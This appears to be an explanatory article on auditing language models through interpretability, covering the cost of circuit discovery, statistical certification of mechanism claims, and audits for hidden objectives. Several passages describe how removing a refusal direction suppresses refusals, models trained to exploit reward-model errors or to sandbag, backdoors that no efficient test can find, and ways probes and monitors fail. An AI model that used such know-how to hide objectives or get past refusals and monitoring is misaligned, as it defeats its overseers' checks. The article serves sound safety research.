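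Testing the map on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly on names absent from the maps' own training data. A map that has found a variable for word order should work regardless of the names used. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will work on other inputs.

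### The cost of finding a circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a method could find circuits without searching through so many sets.

A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces some behaviour with every other neuron removed. The whole network is trivially a sufficient circuit, so an auditor wants a small one. Finding one is NP-hard in many versions of the problem, and harder still in some. Several kinds of approximation are also intractable in general, and the problem remains hard even for shallow networks.

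Less ambitious questions can be much easier to answer. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit, which may contain superfluous neurons but has at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal destroys the behaviour. An auditor can find a breaking point by listing the neurons and removing them in order. The behaviour is present with none removed and gone with all removed, so at least one removal along the way must destroy it. A binary search finds such a removal in about 30 tests, even with a billion neurons. The resulting circuit gives the auditor a neuron to intervene on but doesn't show which of the other neurons matter.

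A local circuit matches the network on a given set of inputs, while a global circuit matches it on every possible input. A circuit that an auditor finds on a test set is local and may not match the network on other inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) belongs to a line of work that tries to close part of this gap by applying methods from network verification to circuits. These methods prove that a property holds throughout a region rather than checking only sampled points, although verifying even a single forward pass can require a lot of computation.

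Adolfi and colleagues' results are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, the simple networks that transformers use after each attention step, so a search may still succeed on a particular trained model. Checking a circuit that someone has already proposed can also take far less computation than finding the smallest one.

### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues worked out how many experiments such a check requires. Their theory starts from a claim, such as "these two heads carry the answer more than 90% of the time", and defines a falsifying mechanism as any mechanism for which the claim is false. The auditor can run certain interventions and observe the results, and wants to assert a false claim with probability at most α.

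If some falsifying mechanism would produce the same results as the real one under every available intervention, the auditor can never rule it out. Otherwise, each trial provides some evidence against it. The average evidence per trial is the information distance D*:

$$D^*=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ ranges over the falsifying ones, and $P^a_\theta$ is the probability distribution over the results of intervention a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that next-token training minimises. The auditor divides the trials among the interventions in proportions w. D* is the evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, under the best choice of w.

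If D* is zero, no valid procedure can assert the claim with probability greater than α, regardless of the number of trials. If D* is positive, any valid procedure that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300.

For the claim about two heads, D* depends on how far their true success rate is above 90%.

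| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of trials at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | about 290 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |

Halving the gap between a circuit's score and its threshold roughly quadruples the testing needed to certify that the circuit passes. A circuit that only just passes may therefore need too much testing to certify, even though the claim is true.

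The test works like a series of bets that the claim is true. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. She multiplies it by 0.94/0.90 after each success and by 0.06/0.10 after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that outcome if the true success rate is 94%, divided by its probability if the rate is 90%. If the true rate is 90% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is 94%, 300 typical trials, with 282 successes and 18 failures, turn the stake into about 21. She can check the stake after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches 20 without increasing the risk of error. He and colleagues use a more elaborate version that doesn't require guessing the true rate in advance. Their audits of circuits required between 3.5 and 19 times the theoretical minimum.

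Access to some of a network's internals does not guarantee that D* is positive. He and colleagues tried to measure integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness, in a four-unit network with one unit unrecorded, and found that very different values were compatible with the same recordings. For some settings of the recorded units, a valid 95% interval would have to cover 84% of the possible range on average, however much data the experimenter collected. In a related case with two hidden units, a single intervention on one hidden unit distinguished networks that had looked identical. An auditor who has recordings from only some of a model's layers could face the same problem.

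### Why small circuits are easier to find than to rule out

An auditor can show that some set of at most three heads is enough by finding just one such set, which He et al. call a witness. But to show that no smaller set is enough, the auditor has to rule out every smaller set.

For the first kind of claim, the auditor can test many candidates and average their stakes. With 1,000 candidates, one stake of 20,000 brings the average to 20 even if all the others are zero. Because stakes grow exponentially, reaching 20,000 takes only about 3.3 times as many trials as reaching 20. In the GPT-2 models, multiplying the evidence from all the candidates took 5 to 143 times as many trials as averaging, because it uses trials on heads that the claim doesn't depend on.

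The usual practice takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Researchers often test many candidates on one batch of prompts and report the best score, which favours candidates that scored well by chance. When He and colleagues did this with 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time.

Ruling out a single bad candidate usually takes very few trials. A pair of heads that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two immediate failures are enough to reject it at α = 0.05. But there are many pairs to test. In language models with 56,280 to 165,600 pairs of heads, He and colleagues needed between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions to rule them all out. The largest of those models has 576 heads and therefore about 32 million sets of three, so ruling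 those out would take far more interventions.

### An audit of 223 claims

He and colleagues then applied the method to seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were completing sentences with the right name, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and ran a pilot study to estimate how well these worked. Before running the actual tests, they recorded their claims and the effort they expected to need to certify each one.

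The audits certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims, and every certified set passed its threshold again on fresh prompts. The audits also certified all 118 claims that no smaller set, or no single head, was enough. In six of the 16 combinations, the two kinds of claim together established the exact size of the circuit. Recalling capitals took exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, and three in the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion. All three models answered at least 99.9% of these questions correctly.

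The 220 successes overstate how often claims about circuits can be certified, because the researchers ran only the tests they predicted would fit within their budget. The 5% limit on errors applies to each claim separately, so in the worst case it allows about 11 false certificates among 223 claims. The repeat tests on fresh prompts make that many errors very unlikely.

The same method worked on a safety mechanism. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on one direction in its hidden states, which is a particular weighted combination of their numbers. With only 120 to 200 trials per model, He and colleagues certified for five models that removing a direction of this kind makes the model refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. On a set of 572 harmful requests, the models refused 65% to 91% before the direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterward.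 Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase. The result therefore shows what controls how a response begins, but not whether the models went on to give useful help with the harmful request.

### What a certificate leaves out

The largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026, and it ran with its weights rounded to four bits. The circuit tasks were short prompts with one-token answers, which the models got right at least 98.3% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a long chain of thought or a task that takes an agent hours.

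The circuit tests also covered only attention heads, and only at the last token. If a model is asked for the capital of France, swapping the outputs of two heads at that token can show that the answer passes through them. It doesn't show how the model retrieved the answer, because the rest of the network still runs as usual and earlier layers may have already worked it out.

A certificate also establishes only the claim the auditor tested. An auditor can certify that a known direction controls refusal, but "this model has no hidden objective" is a claim about every mechanism the network might contain, and nobody has a complete list of those. Mahran notes that a probe cannot prove something is absent if it gives the same reading for hidden states that differ in the relevant way. For example, a probe that reports only the language of a text would give the same reading for an honest answer and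 a dishonest one in French. A second probe helps only if it separates states that the first does not. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will find.

### An interpreter and its programs

A different objection is that a language model can run programs supplied as text. A processor uses the same circuits to run a text editor or a virus, so an engineer who understood every transistor still wouldn't know which programs its owner would install. Similarly, if a model's weights act as a general interpreter and the prompt supplies the program, an audit of the weights won't show which programs the model will run.

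Schuurmans and colleagues prompted a Gemini model to act as a universal computer. A perfect audit might find a mechanism that reads two symbols and returns the output of the matching rule. The same mechanism would run a program that sorts names or one that guesses passwords, depending on the string it received. An auditor could therefore describe every step correctly and still not know what the system was going to do. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given nontrivial property.

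In ordinary deployments, a model receives instructions from its developer, users, and documents it retrieves, and an agent may also read notes it wrote in an earlier session. Any of this text can change what the system computes without changing its weights.

The objection has less force when the weights favour some programs over others. Refusal, for example, affects which instructions a model will carry out, and He and colleagues showed that an auditor can study it with few resources. Some limits on the interpreter, such as the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, can also hold for every program. But a harmful program may take a form that the refusal mechanism doesn't detect, and the autoregressive loop allows long computations despite the limit on each pass.

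The best reply to the objection is to audit the system while it runs. The program has to enter the system somewhere, and in most current systems it enters as text. An auditor can record the prompts, the chain of thought and the contents of memory, and can measure and intervene on hidden states as the model works. Computer security engineers similarly look for malware in files and running processes rather than in the design of the chip.

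The theory of He and colleagues can accommodate this, because the auditor chooses which prompts to sample. She could use a company's actual instructions, its memory files and a random sample of its users' requests instead of short sentences about Mary and John. The certificate would then apply to that deployment. He and colleagues point out that even someone with full access to a model's weights has to rely on a sample, since "prompts are too many to enumerate". If the company changed the instructions or the agent wrote new notes, the old sample might no longer be representative, so she would have to test again.

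Monitoring a running system is also difficult because an interpreter may reuse the same part of its hidden states for different purposes, as a computer reuses memory. A pattern that represents the position of a ball in one program could represent a digit of an account number in another, so a probe fitted on the first program would give misleading readings on the second. The maps that failed on unfamiliar names show how easily such a tool can depend on the examples used to build it. Audits at run time are therefore more promising for mechanisms that do the same job in many programs, as refusal seems to, than for the variables of a new program.

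### Blinded audits

A blinded audit tests the auditors. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

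Three of the four teams found it. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many components that people can try to label. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find it. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much access to the internals helped by itself.

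This audit was also a favourable case for studying weights, because the researchers had trained the objective into them. An objective that an agent picked up from a document or its own notes would not be in the weights.

Other audits have gone less well. In the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors at first wrongly flagged every model that was not sandbagging. A method that flags every model would never miss a hidden objective, so a useful test of an audit method has to include models without one.

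A test of an auditing method has to include many models. A team that found the planted objective in all 29 of the models it tested could be 95% confident that its method misses fewer than one in ten such objectives. That bound would apply only to objectives planted in a similar way.
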